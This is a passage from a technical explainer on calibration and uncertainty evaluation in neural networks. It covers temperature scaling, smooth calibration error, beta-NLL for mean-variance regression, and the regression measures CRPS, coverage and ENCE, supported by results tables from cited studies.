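| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 4.39 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.452 | 90% |
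| 6.59 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.661 | 90% |

Training NLL falls almost to zero while test NLL doubles. This is statistical overfitting, since NLL on fresh images exposes it.

Training ECE does not reveal the problem either. In *ESD*, Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) tracked ECE while training a network on NLL. It approached zero on the training images as it rose on the test images, because confidence close to 1 is well calibrated on images that the network always classifies correctly. For the same reason, adding a calibration penalty to the loss does little if the penalty is computed on the same images as NLL. Yoon and colleagues therefore set aside a tenth of the training images for the penalty and computed NLL on the rest, following Karandikar and colleagues.

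### The 2017 experiments on overconfidence

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet had a much lower test error than LeNet (27.8% against 44.9%) but a higher expected calibration error (16.5% against 4.9%).

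Guo and colleagues then varied the design of their networks. ECE rose with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). As they strengthened weight decay, calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This fits the mechanism above, because penalising large weights also discourages large logits, but they did not claim to have shown what causes the overconfidence.

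Their clearest evidence of overfitting is one training run on CIFAR-100, again with a 110-layer ResNet, but one that randomly skips layers during training. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and test NLL both dropped at once. From then on, test NLL rose while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. The network classified more images correctly, but it also became so confident that each remaining mistake added much more to the NLL.

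Someone who tracked only test error would have missed the growing overconfidence, while stopping training at the lowest test NLL would have lost about two percentage points of accuracy.

These results are for networks from 2017. Berta and colleagues note that newer architectures are often well calibrated without any correction, but that the problem tends to return when developers fine-tune them on a small dataset. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares newer image classifiers before and after temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. The architectures that were best calibrated on ordinary test images were also best calibrated on images from other sources.

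### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted class stays the same.

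Developers choose T by minimising NLL on held-out images, without changing the network's weights. For the last row of the two-class table, the best value is T = 3, which returns the gap to 2.20 and the confidence to 0.9. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the best temperature as the one at which the average NLL implied by the model's own probabilities equals the NLL observed on the held-out images. Before scaling, the probabilities in the last row imply an average NLL of 0.010, but the observed value is 0.661. With T = 3, both are 0.325.

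Guo and colleagues tested the method on many networks and found it surprisingly effective. They chose the temperature using separate validation images. Four of their results are below.

| Network and dataset | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
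| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.896 | 0.866 |

Temperature scaling does not change the refinement term, so the fall in NLL estimates how much of the original loss was miscalibration that a single temperature could correct. That share is 30% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, 3% for the ResNet on ImageNet and under 1% for LeNet. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's NLL was 10% lower than LeNet's before scaling and 37% lower after it, so overconfidence had offset most of the ResNet's advantage.

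Minimising NLL worsens calibration during training but improves it during temperature scaling. The usual explanation is that training fits a huge number of weights to images the network sees repeatedly, while temperature scaling fits one number to new images, some of which the network gets wrong. Results from matrix scaling support this explanation. This method replaces the temperature with a matrix of weights and a constant for each class, a total of 10,100 numbers for 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted these on the 5,000 validation images of CIFAR-100, the ResNet's ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5% and its test error from 27.8% to 38.8%.

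Mattei and Loureiro doubt that overfitting alone explains poor calibration. Theoretical studies of logistic regression with very many inputs found that calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows. They also report that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling when researchers regularise it carefully.

### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property, so any other linear method could raise or lower accuracy.

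Temperature scaling moves every prediction's confidence in the same direction. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of the images where its confidence is 0.95, and on 80% of those where its confidence is 0.70. The first group needs a temperature of about 1.34 and the second needs about 0.61, so no single temperature calibrates both. Isotonic regression could fix this case, because it can lower high confidences and raise low ones.

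Berta and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a single temperature is enough to calibrate a classifier. The two classes are equally common, their inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the classifier is linear. The length of the classifier's weight vector, suitably measured, determines its confidence, and the vector's direction determines how well it separates the classes. Some rescaling always matches the confidence to the separation and makes the calibration error exactly zero. If one class is more common, the rescaling also needs a constant term.

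If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out images, NLL keeps falling as confidence rises, just as in training, so the fitted T goes to zero and the rescaled model becomes completely certain of every answer. This can easily happen by chance, since a classifier with 99% accuracy gets 100 images in a row right about 37% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence. Berta and colleagues instead mix the scaled probabilities with the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 1/(N + 1) for N held-out images. Neither remedy helps if the images in use differ from the held-out ones, because the method assumes that both come from the same distribution.

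### The loss that a simple adjustment could still remove

The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues mentioned earlier links calibration error to the amount of loss that a smooth adjustment could still remove. It has an exact form for yes-or-no outcomes. Let f be the stated probability and y the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

The post-processing gap is the most that replacing each prediction f with f + η(f) can reduce the average squared loss (y − f)². The adjusted prediction must stay between 0 and 1, and the adjustment η(f) may not change faster than f itself, so it can't jump suddenly.

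The smooth calibration error is the largest average of (y − f) × η(f) over all functions η that, again, may not change faster than f and lie between −1 and 1. If the event happens with frequency f at every value of f, y − f averages to zero at each value, and so does the product for any η. If f is too low in one region and too high in another, an η that is positive in the first and negative in the second gives a positive average.

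The theorem says that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

Forecaster B from the earlier example, who forecasts 0.99 and 0.01 when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, has a smooth calibration error of 0.0441. Moving B's forecasts to the true probabilities lowers the squared loss by 0.0081, which is between the square of that error (0.0441² = 0.0019) and twice that error (2 × 0.0441 = 0.0882).

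The proof starts by expanding the squared loss after an adjustment. The fall in loss is

2 × average of (y − f)η(f) − average of η(f)².

The first average is at most the smooth calibration error and the second is never negative, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from adjusting the forecasts by βη(f), where β is the smooth calibration error and η is the function that attains it. The loss then falls by at least 2β² − β² = β². Clipping the adjusted forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 never increases the loss.

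The theorem has to be modified for NLL because NLL has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that happens one time in a thousand has an infinite NLL but a smooth calibration error of only 0.001. Błasiok and colleagues therefore adjust the logit instead of the probability, by at most 4, and also define smooth calibration error in terms of the logit. The most that such an adjustment can lower NLL is then between 2 times the square of this error and 4 times the error. The ordinary smooth calibration error is no larger than the logit version, so if no such adjustment can lower NLL by more than 0.0002, the ordinary error is at most 0.01.

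This explains why minimising a proper loss over a limited family of models only sometimes gives calibration. A decision tree sorts the inputs into groups and assigns a probability to each. Changing those probabilities gives another tree with the same groups, so the tree with the lowest loss has a gap of zero and is calibrated. Logistic regression doesn't allow such changes, and it was not calibrated in the earlier example with two steps.

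A similar guarantee holds for models trained with a complexity penalty. Suppose training minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, such as the number of layers, and that any adjustment of the outputs adds at most one unit of complexity. An adjustment that lowered the best model's loss by more than λ would also lower this total, which is impossible because the best model already minimises it. Its gap is therefore at most λ, and its smooth calibration error is at most the square root of λ.

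All of this concerns the loss on the whole population, not on the training images. The training NLL of the ResNet on CIFAR-100 could barely fall any further, but a single temperature still reduced its test NLL by 0.45.

### Small smooth calibration error and bad decisions

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that smooth calibration error is, up to a constant factor, the earth mover's distance from the forecasts and outcomes to the nearest perfectly calibrated set. This distance measures how much probability one has to move and how far.

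But forecasts that are close to calibrated can still lead to bad decisions. Gopalan and colleagues show that the smooth calibration error can be arbitrarily small while a bounded proper loss stays at 1, even though relabelling the forecasts would reduce the loss to 0. Suppose a forecaster says 0.49 when an event is certain to happen and 0.51 when it is certain not to, and the two cases are equally common. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, since moving every forecast by 0.01 to 0.5 would make them calibrated. ECE would be 0.51 with ten equal bins and 0 with fifteen. Yet someone who bets on the event whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses every bet, and would win every bet by doing the opposite. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues doesn't cover this missed gain, because replacing 0.49 with 1 and 0.51 with 0 is a sudden jump.

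Adding random noise to the forecasts before using them limits the damage. With uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the same person would lose 55% of the bets, against 50% with a constant forecast of 0.5. An earlier result showed that noisy forecasts are guaranteed to do almost as well as any nearby calibrated forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues extend this to nearby forecasts that aren't calibrated, and to arbitrary relabellings of them, as long as those forecasts also receive noise. More noise protects better against small errors in the forecasts but discards more information. The best noise width is about the square root of the smooth calibration error, and the guaranteed limit on the extra loss is then of the same order. For an error of 0.01, that means noise of about 0.1, which is large for a probability.

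### Stopping at the lowest validation loss

In the run that Guo and colleagues plotted, accuracy kept improving after test NLL had started to rise. This fits Berta and colleagues' finding that the refinement and calibration terms of the loss reach their minimums at different epochs. The network may still be learning to separate the classes better, which lowers the refinement term, while its growing confidence raises the calibration term.

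Stopping at the lowest validation NLL is therefore a compromise, and developers who plan to use temperature scaling don't need to make it. Berta and colleagues instead choose the epoch with the lowest validation NLL after temperature scaling. They left out weight decay in the ResNet-18 run described earlier to make the overconfidence worse and the illustration stronger.

Their main image experiments did use weight decay. They trained ResNet-18 and a wider network, WideResNet, ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a tenth of the training images kept for validation. The table compares the two stopping rules, with temperature scaling on the final model in both cases.

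| Network and dataset | NLL, ordinary rule | NLL, new rule | Accuracy, ordinary rule | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
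| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The new rule lowered test NLL by about 3% on CIFAR-100, clearly more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the gain in accuracy was clearer than the gain in NLL, and on SVHN the two rules performed about equally. ECE would have been a poor measure for comparing the rules on CIFAR-10, because it was between 0.6% and 0.7% under both even though the new rule gave noticeably better accuracy. Stopping at the lowest Brier score did as well as the new rule on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

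On 196 tabular datasets, the new rule's advantage became clear only at around 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them for validation. With fewer, the results were noisy, and Berta and colleagues warn that the rule can itself overfit a small validation set.

Refinement doesn't always improve for longer than calibration. In a theoretical analysis of logistic regression, the researchers varied the strength of regularisation instead of the training time. When most inputs were about equally informative, calibration was best at an earlier point than refinement, as in their image experiments. When only a few inputs were informative, the order reversed. Choosing by refinement and then recalibrating lowered the loss in both cases, by up to 25% where the two best points were far apart.

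### A comparison on 17 calibration measures

Temperature scaling has many alternatives. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 existing recalibration methods with a new one on 15 tasks, each a trained image classifier with a dataset. Of the 17 measures of calibration error it used, ten concern only the confidence in the top answer and seven concern the probabilities of all the classes.

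Their method sorts the predicted probabilities, takes 200 neighbouring ones at a time, and penalises the difference between their average and the observed frequency. They argue that NLL and the Brier score overfit because each image supplies only one label, whereas a group of 200 gives a steadier estimate of the true frequency. With groups of one, squared differences and no weights or tolerance, their loss becomes the Brier score. The argument is stronger for flexible methods than for temperature scaling, which fits a single number to thousands of images, so the randomness of individual labels largely averages out.

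The table gives the calibration error left after recalibration, as a share of the original error and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Measure | Temperature scaling | Best of the 20 earlier methods | h-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, bins of equal width | 0.387 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| ECE, bins with equal numbers of cases | 0.391 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Classwise ECE, summed over classes | 0.754 | 0.681 | 0.471 |
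| Classwise ECE with a threshold | 0.692 | 0.473 | 0.223 |
| Kernel estimate for all classes jointly | 0.787 | 0.681 | 0.279 |

h-calibration has the best average on all 17 measures, but Huang and colleagues were testing their own method, and some of the margins are tiny. On ECE with equally filled bins it beat an earlier method based on Gaussian processes by 0.245 to 0.248. They also selected the fitted model differently for different measures, using one version of ECE for the top-answer measures and a classwise version for the others. This follows an earlier study, but it means that the results don't show one fitted model winning on all 17.

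The largest margins are on the measures that cover all the classes, but some of these are hard to interpret. For a ResNet on ImageNet, the kernel estimate is 0.00005 for h-calibration and 0.026 for temperature scaling. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that such estimates have biases that are difficult to control with 1,000 classes.

Temperature scaling can improve calibration by one measure and worsen it by another, which top-answer ECE alone would not show. On an ImageNet transformer, scaling raised the thresholded classwise error from 0.025 to 0.037 but lowered the kernel estimate from 0.060 to 0.024. Whether scaling helped this model depends on which kind of calibration the user needs.

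Even so, all 17 measures concern calibration, so a model that always predicted the class frequencies would still score almost perfectly on them, given enough test data. Huang and colleagues exclude NLL and the Brier score from the 17 because those scores also depend on how well a model separates the classes. They report NLL only for reference.

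## Regression networks that predict a mean and a variance

Many networks predict a number instead of a class, such as the strength of a concrete sample or the next position of a robot's gripper. To express uncertainty, they often output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input, which describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the outcome y. Statisticians call these models heteroscedastic, meaning that the noise can differ from one input to the next. Developers usually train them to minimize NLL and often rank them by it too. A low NLL can hide two faults. The network may predict a large variance for hard cases instead of learning to predict their outcomes accurately, or accurate means may produce the low score despite poor variances.

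### How Gaussian NLL weights the cases

The Gaussian density at y is exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²). Minus its logarithm gives the loss on one case:

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises error, but less so when the stated variance is large. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The first term doesn't contain μ, so differentiating with respect to μ leaves

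gradient for the mean = (μ − y)/σ².

Suppose a network predicts a mean that is 1 too high in two cases, with a variance of 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. The gradients of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to the predicted mean are 10 and 0.1, so the first is 100 times as large as the second. With squared error, the two gradients would be equal.

This weighting is right when the variance reflects real noise, because a very noisy outcome provides little information about the mean. But a network also learns to predict a high variance where it hasn't yet learned the pattern. The high variance then reduces the weight of those cases in training, so the network may never learn them. A calibration check won't reveal this, since the predicted variance matches the network's actual errors.

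Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks to fit a simple sine curve, 0.4 sin(2πx), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error found the best fit in about 100,000 updates, but one trained with Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) still fitted only part of the curve after 10 million. Changing the optimiser, the architecture or other training settings did not reliably help.

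The network first learned roughly the best straight line and set its variance to match the remaining errors. It then began to fit the curve from the left, and its variance in the fitted part shrank towards 0.0001. If the typical error in the unfitted part is 0.2, the matching variance is 0.04, so the same error counts 400 times less there than in the fitted part. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often the network effectively sees each point. With 1,000 points seen equally often, each would have a 0.001 probability of being sampled, but for points in the unfitted part the effective probability fell to about 0.00001.

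Training gets stuck at a poor fit, which shows up as a high root mean squared error (RMSE). The true curve still has the lowest possible NLL, so the score has the right optimum. The fit is poor on the training data too, so this isn't statistical overfitting.

### The beta-NLL remedy and later tests

Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each case's loss by σ^(2β), where β is between 0 and 1, and treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

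(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β).

With β = 0 the loss is ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 its gradient with respect to the mean is that of squared error. With β = 0.5, the recommended starting point, an error at variance 0.1 produces a gradient ten times as large as the same error at variance 10, compared with a hundred times as large under ordinary NLL.

Every tested value of β above 0 fixed the problem on the sine curve. The loss was also tested on simulated robotics data, where the network predicts how an object will move. The table gives test results for a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The Student-t row is for a network that predicts a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

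| Training loss | RMSE | Test log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.00102 | 21.3 |
| Squared error | 0.00103 | not applicable |
| Student-t | 0.00117 | 30.4 |

Training on NLL gave the worst RMSE and also the worst log-likelihood, even though log-likelihood is the quantity it optimises. The log-likelihood also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3. Student-t had by far the best log-likelihood, but its predicted means were less accurate than those from β-NLL or squared error. On a simpler task with a sliding object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the cases the NLL network had treated as noise were the most important ones, in which objects interacted physically.

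β-NLL did not win everywhere. On 12 standard regression datasets, plain squared error was best or statistically tied for best in RMSE on all 12, compared with 7 for β = 0.5 and 5 for NLL. When they predicted depth from photographs of rooms, β = 0.5 improved RMSE slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but lowered log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5.

Researchers still use the method. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, includes it as a standard baseline, along with a stricter alternative in which the variance does not affect how the network learns the mean. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppressed gradient for datasets in which some outcome values are rare. *Halo* (2026), on time-series forecasting, trains with β-NLL for stability but needs the full NLL to compare a Gaussian with other distributions. Seitzer and colleagues had warned that the value of β-NLL does not measure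 a model's quality, and recommended monitoring ordinary NLL and, optionally, RMSE during training.

*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) reports a less favourable result for β-NLL, in networks trained to infer a simulator's settings from its output. Using β-NLL with β = 1 raised test log-likelihood by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the gain from cross-fitting, which learns the variance from errors on data that the mean was not trained on. β-NLL barely changed the accuracy of the mean, and the network remained overconfident because of statistical overfitting. Errors on the training data are smaller than errors on new data, so a variance fitted to the training errors is too small, even when β-NLL reweights the cases.

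Overfitting to Gaussian NLL has no limit, because a density can be arbitrarily high and so the loss has no lower bound, whereas a classifier's NLL can't go below zero. If the predicted mean passes exactly through one training point, the error term there is zero and the loss falls without limit as σ shrinks towards zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) studies networks large enough to do this. With too little regularisation of the mean, the network fits every training outcome and predicts almost no noise. With too much, it predicts a nearly constant mean and treats all variation as noise. The change between these extremes is abrupt, and repeated runs can reach different solutions.

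Wong-Toi and colleagues also prove, in an idealised version of the problem, that regularising only the mean or only the variance still leaves the loss without a lower bound. Developers therefore need to regularise both. Searching over two regularisation strengths takes a lot of computation, but their theory reduces the search to a single line.

### Reducing errors versus describing them

NLL on fresh data can fall because the network makes smaller errors or because it predicts their size more accurately. Kelen, Jung and Benczúr (2025), in *Quantification vs. Reduction*, object that NLL rewards both without distinguishing between them, although papers often cite it as evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

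The effect is easy to calculate. If the errors follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the model states exactly that, the squared error averages σ², so the average NLL is

½ log(2πσ²) + ½.

Halving σ lowers the NLL by ln 2, or 0.693. Calibration is perfect in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from smaller errors. *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021) shows more generally that the NLLs of two perfectly calibrated Gaussians differ by log(σ₂/σ₁), which makes it hard to say what value of NLL is good.

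A gain of this size can outweigh serious miscalibration. The table compares three invented models with zero-mean Gaussian errors. Each predicts a single standard deviation for all cases, which is correct for D and F but 40% too small for E. The columns on the right show measures explained below.

| Model | True σ of errors | Stated σ | NLL | CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean squared standardised residual | ENCE |
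|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 | 2.112 | 1.128 | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.6 | 1.797 | 0.592 | 76% | 2.78 | 0.67 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1.419 | 0.564 | 95% | 1 | 0 |

E has a better NLL than D, but almost a quarter of outcomes fall outside its 95% intervals. If someone replaced D with E and reported only the lower NLL, readers might conclude that the uncertainty estimates had improved.

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) cites a real example. The 2016 paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout, a popular way to estimate a network's uncertainty, reported test log-likelihoods at least comparable to those of two rival methods on ten datasets. But Monte Carlo dropout also had a lower RMSE on nine of the ten, so it's unclear how much of its log-likelihood advantage came from better uncertainty estimates.

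Kelen and colleagues argue that the theory of proper scores does not settle the matter. If the outcome contains no noise, the only uncertainty is about the model's own error, so the distribution it should output changes whenever its predicted mean does. Strictly speaking, the theory still applies, because the true distribution is then a spike at the right answer and no other forecast scores better. But no trained network outputs that spike for every input, and propriety gives little guidance on how to rank models that fall short of it. If the goal is only the best forecasts, smaller errors are a real improvement and NLL should reward them. The objection matters when the claim is about the uncertainty estimates themselves.

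Researchers disagree about whether NLL favours narrow or wide distributions. Jung (2026), in *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration*, writes that it tends to reward narrow ones at the expense of calibration. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, cite a result that it favours less informative ones. Both claims can be true. For errors of a fixed size, NLL penalises overconfidence more, rising by 0.807 when a model states half the true standard deviation and by 0.318 when it states double. But when the errors also shrink, as they do from D to E, an overconfident model can still get a better NLL.

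### RMSE, coverage and interval width

RMSE is the square root of the average of (y − μ)². It reveals when a network has stopped fitting the mean on hard cases, but it does not depend on the predicted variance, so E and F have the same RMSE.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. For a Gaussian, the 95% interval runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ, and 95% of outcomes should fall inside it. Coverage doesn't depend on how accurate the mean is, as long as σ matches the size of the errors, which is why D and F agree. Widening every interval can raise coverage, so researchers usually report the average width as well.

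A model's intervals can have the right coverage on average and still be wrong for every individual case. Suppose half the cases have errors with standard deviation 1, the other half have errors with standard deviation 3, and the model gives the same interval of ±3.85 for all of them. This covers practically all of the first half and 80% of the second, or 90% overall. Intervals of ±1.645 for the first half and ±4.935 for the second would cover 90% of each, with a smaller average of ±3.29. The average width therefore gives a hint of the problem here, while the overall coverage is the same in both cases.

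Sluijterman and colleagues tested this with simulated data, so they knew the true curve and noise and could compute coverage at each input. The noise varied with the input, but both methods they compared, Monte Carlo dropout and the bootstrap, assumed it was constant. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction many times while switching off random parts of the network, and the bootstrap trains many networks on resampled data. Over 100 simulations, the bootstrap's 90% intervals covered 86% of test outcomes on average and dropout's covered 83%, so the bootstrap looked slightly better.

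They then averaged the coverage at each input over the simulations and computed its mean squared difference from 0.9. This was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.005 for dropout, which reverses the ranking. Dropout's average shortfall of 0.07 contributes about 0.07² = 0.0049, nearly all of its total, so its intervals were slightly too narrow at almost every input. The bootstrap's average shortfall of 0.04 contributes only 0.0016. The rest comes from variation between inputs, where its coverage typically differed from its average by about 10 percentage points.

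In another simulation, with little training data in the middle of the input range, dropout's 80% intervals covered 83% of outcomes and the bootstrap's covered 87%. Dropout looked better this time because its coverage was closer to the target. But epistemic uncertainty should grow where data are scarce, and dropout's estimate of it shrank there, while the bootstrap's grew. This error barely affects coverage of the outcomes, because most of the spread in outcomes is noise. Such simulations have the drawback of needing a known truth, so for real problems researchers have to construct one that resembles their data.

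### Standardised residuals and CRPS

A standardised residual is the error divided by the stated standard deviation:

z = (y − μ)/σ.

If the predicted distributions are correct, the standardized residuals z follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (2021) recommends statistics of z² because they measure the quality of the uncertainty separately from accuracy. Even poor predictions can have realistic uncertainties. An average z² above 1 means overconfidence, and E's average is 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78.

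To correct the stated σ values, one can multiply them all by the same factor s. NLL is lowest when s² equals the average z². For E, s is 1.67, and this scaling turns E into F. The method is the regression counterpart of temperature scaling. It leaves the predicted means unchanged, just as temperature scaling leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

But the average z², like average coverage, can hide miscalibration that cancels out across cases. If it is 0.5 on half the cases and 1.5 on the other half, the overall average is still 1. Plotting the residuals by stated uncertainty helps reveal this. For example, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, found more small errors than expected in a model of chemical data. A second plot, of actual error against stated uncertainty, showed that the model overestimated its errors where its stated uncertainty was highest.

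The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the entire stated distribution with the outcome. Let F(t) be the stated probability that the outcome is at most t. Then

CRPS = integral over all t of (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt,

where 1[y ≤ t] is 1 if the outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise. For each t, the integrand is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast, and CRPS adds these up over all t. For a Gaussian forecast it equals

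σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. CRPS is strictly proper, has the same unit as the outcome, and reduces to the absolute error if the model states a single number with no uncertainty.

CRPS penalizes overconfidence much less than NLL does. If a model predicts a standard deviation of 0.001 and its mean is off by 0.01, its NLL on that case is about 44, but its CRPS is only 0.0094, slightly less than the absolute error. Jung notes this difference for outcomes that are almost free of noise. The weaker penalty makes CRPS robust to a few bad cases, but also barely sensitive to some calibration faults. For example, E's CRPS is only 5% worse than F's, although E's intervals are 40% too narrow.

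CRPS doesn't separate reduction from quantification either. When the predicted Gaussian matches the true distribution, CRPS averages σ/√π, so halving the errors halves the score. Pinball loss scores predicted quantiles, and its average over all quantile levels is half the CRPS. Chung and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that for any model with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, another model has a lower pinball loss at every level but worse calibration.

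### Quantile calibration and ENCE

Coverage checks a single interval. A stricter test, which Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed in 2018, checks many levels at once. For each level p, say 10%, 20% and so on, one counts the share p̂ of outcomes that fall below the stated p-quantile. The calibration error is then

sum over levels of w × (p − p̂)²,

where the weights w are often equal. It is zero if the shares match at every level.

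Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, showed that uncertainties can pass a test that compares expected and observed coverage even if they contain no information about the noise. They generated 50,000 cases in which the noise grew with the input, trained a network to predict the outcome, and gave each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. They then recalibrated these uncertainties on 6,000 separate cases with isotonic regression, which replaced each stated confidence level with the share of outcomes it actually covered. Afterwards, the expected and observed shares matched almost perfectly, but the uncertainties were still unrelated to the true noise.

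They also give an example that needs no recalibration:

1. The outcome y follows a standard Gaussian.
2. For each case, the forecaster draws an unrelated number from a standard Gaussian and drops its sign.
3. The forecaster uses the result as the scale of a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, centred on zero.

The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so y divided by the stated scale does too. Exactly 90% of outcomes then fall below the stated 90% quantile, and likewise at every other level, so the forecaster passes the test perfectly even though it draws its uncertainties at random.

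The test fails because it averages over all cases, which lets excessive and insufficient uncertainty cancel out. Levi and colleagues instead compare cases with similar stated uncertainty. They sort the cases by σ and divide them into bins of equal size. In each bin, they compute the root of the average stated variance (RMV) and the RMSE. The expected normalised calibration error is

ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

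The random uncertainties clearly fail this test, because RMV rises from bin to bin while RMSE doesn't follow it. Levi and colleagues used ENCE to check the single-factor recalibration described above, applying it to a detector that draws boxes around objects in road scenes. Factors between 1.1 and 1.2 lowered ENCE from 16.5% to 8.3% for the horizontal position of the boxes and from 25.4% to 4.7% for the vertical position. The isotonic method lowered them further, to 6.0% and 3.9%, so it can still be useful even though the quantile test it is based on is flawed.

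ENCE has its own weaknesses. A model can get an ENCE of zero, as D and F do, by predicting the same σ for every case, if that σ equals its overall RMSE. This is the regression version of mean replacement. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted σ values divided by their average. It is zero for a constant σ, but a high value doesn't prove that the uncertainties are good, since random ones vary too. ENCE also measures only the size of errors, not the shape of their distribution. A low ENCE on familiar data doesn't guarantee good uncertainties on new kinds of data. In *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction*, networks that predict a mean and a variance were well calibrated by ENCE but did poorly on two measures of how their uncertainties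 behaved on unfamiliar molecules.

### A benchmark of conflicting measures

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) used 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets to test how often such measures disagree. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of five small networks with Gaussian NLL on 70% of the data and evaluated it on the rest.

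First, they ranked the datasets by how well the ensemble did on each measure, and compared the rankings. On the real datasets, the measures formed two groups that mostly agreed internally. One contained NLL, CRPS and RMSE, and the other contained several measures based on coverage or quantiles, with ENCE agreeing less closely with this second group. Correlations between the groups ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. On a dataset of forest fires, the model scored as highly reliable on the first group but got the worst scores of all on the second. The groups persisted on the synthetic datasets, which had no noise, although ENCE tended to rank these datasets in the opposite order to most other measures.

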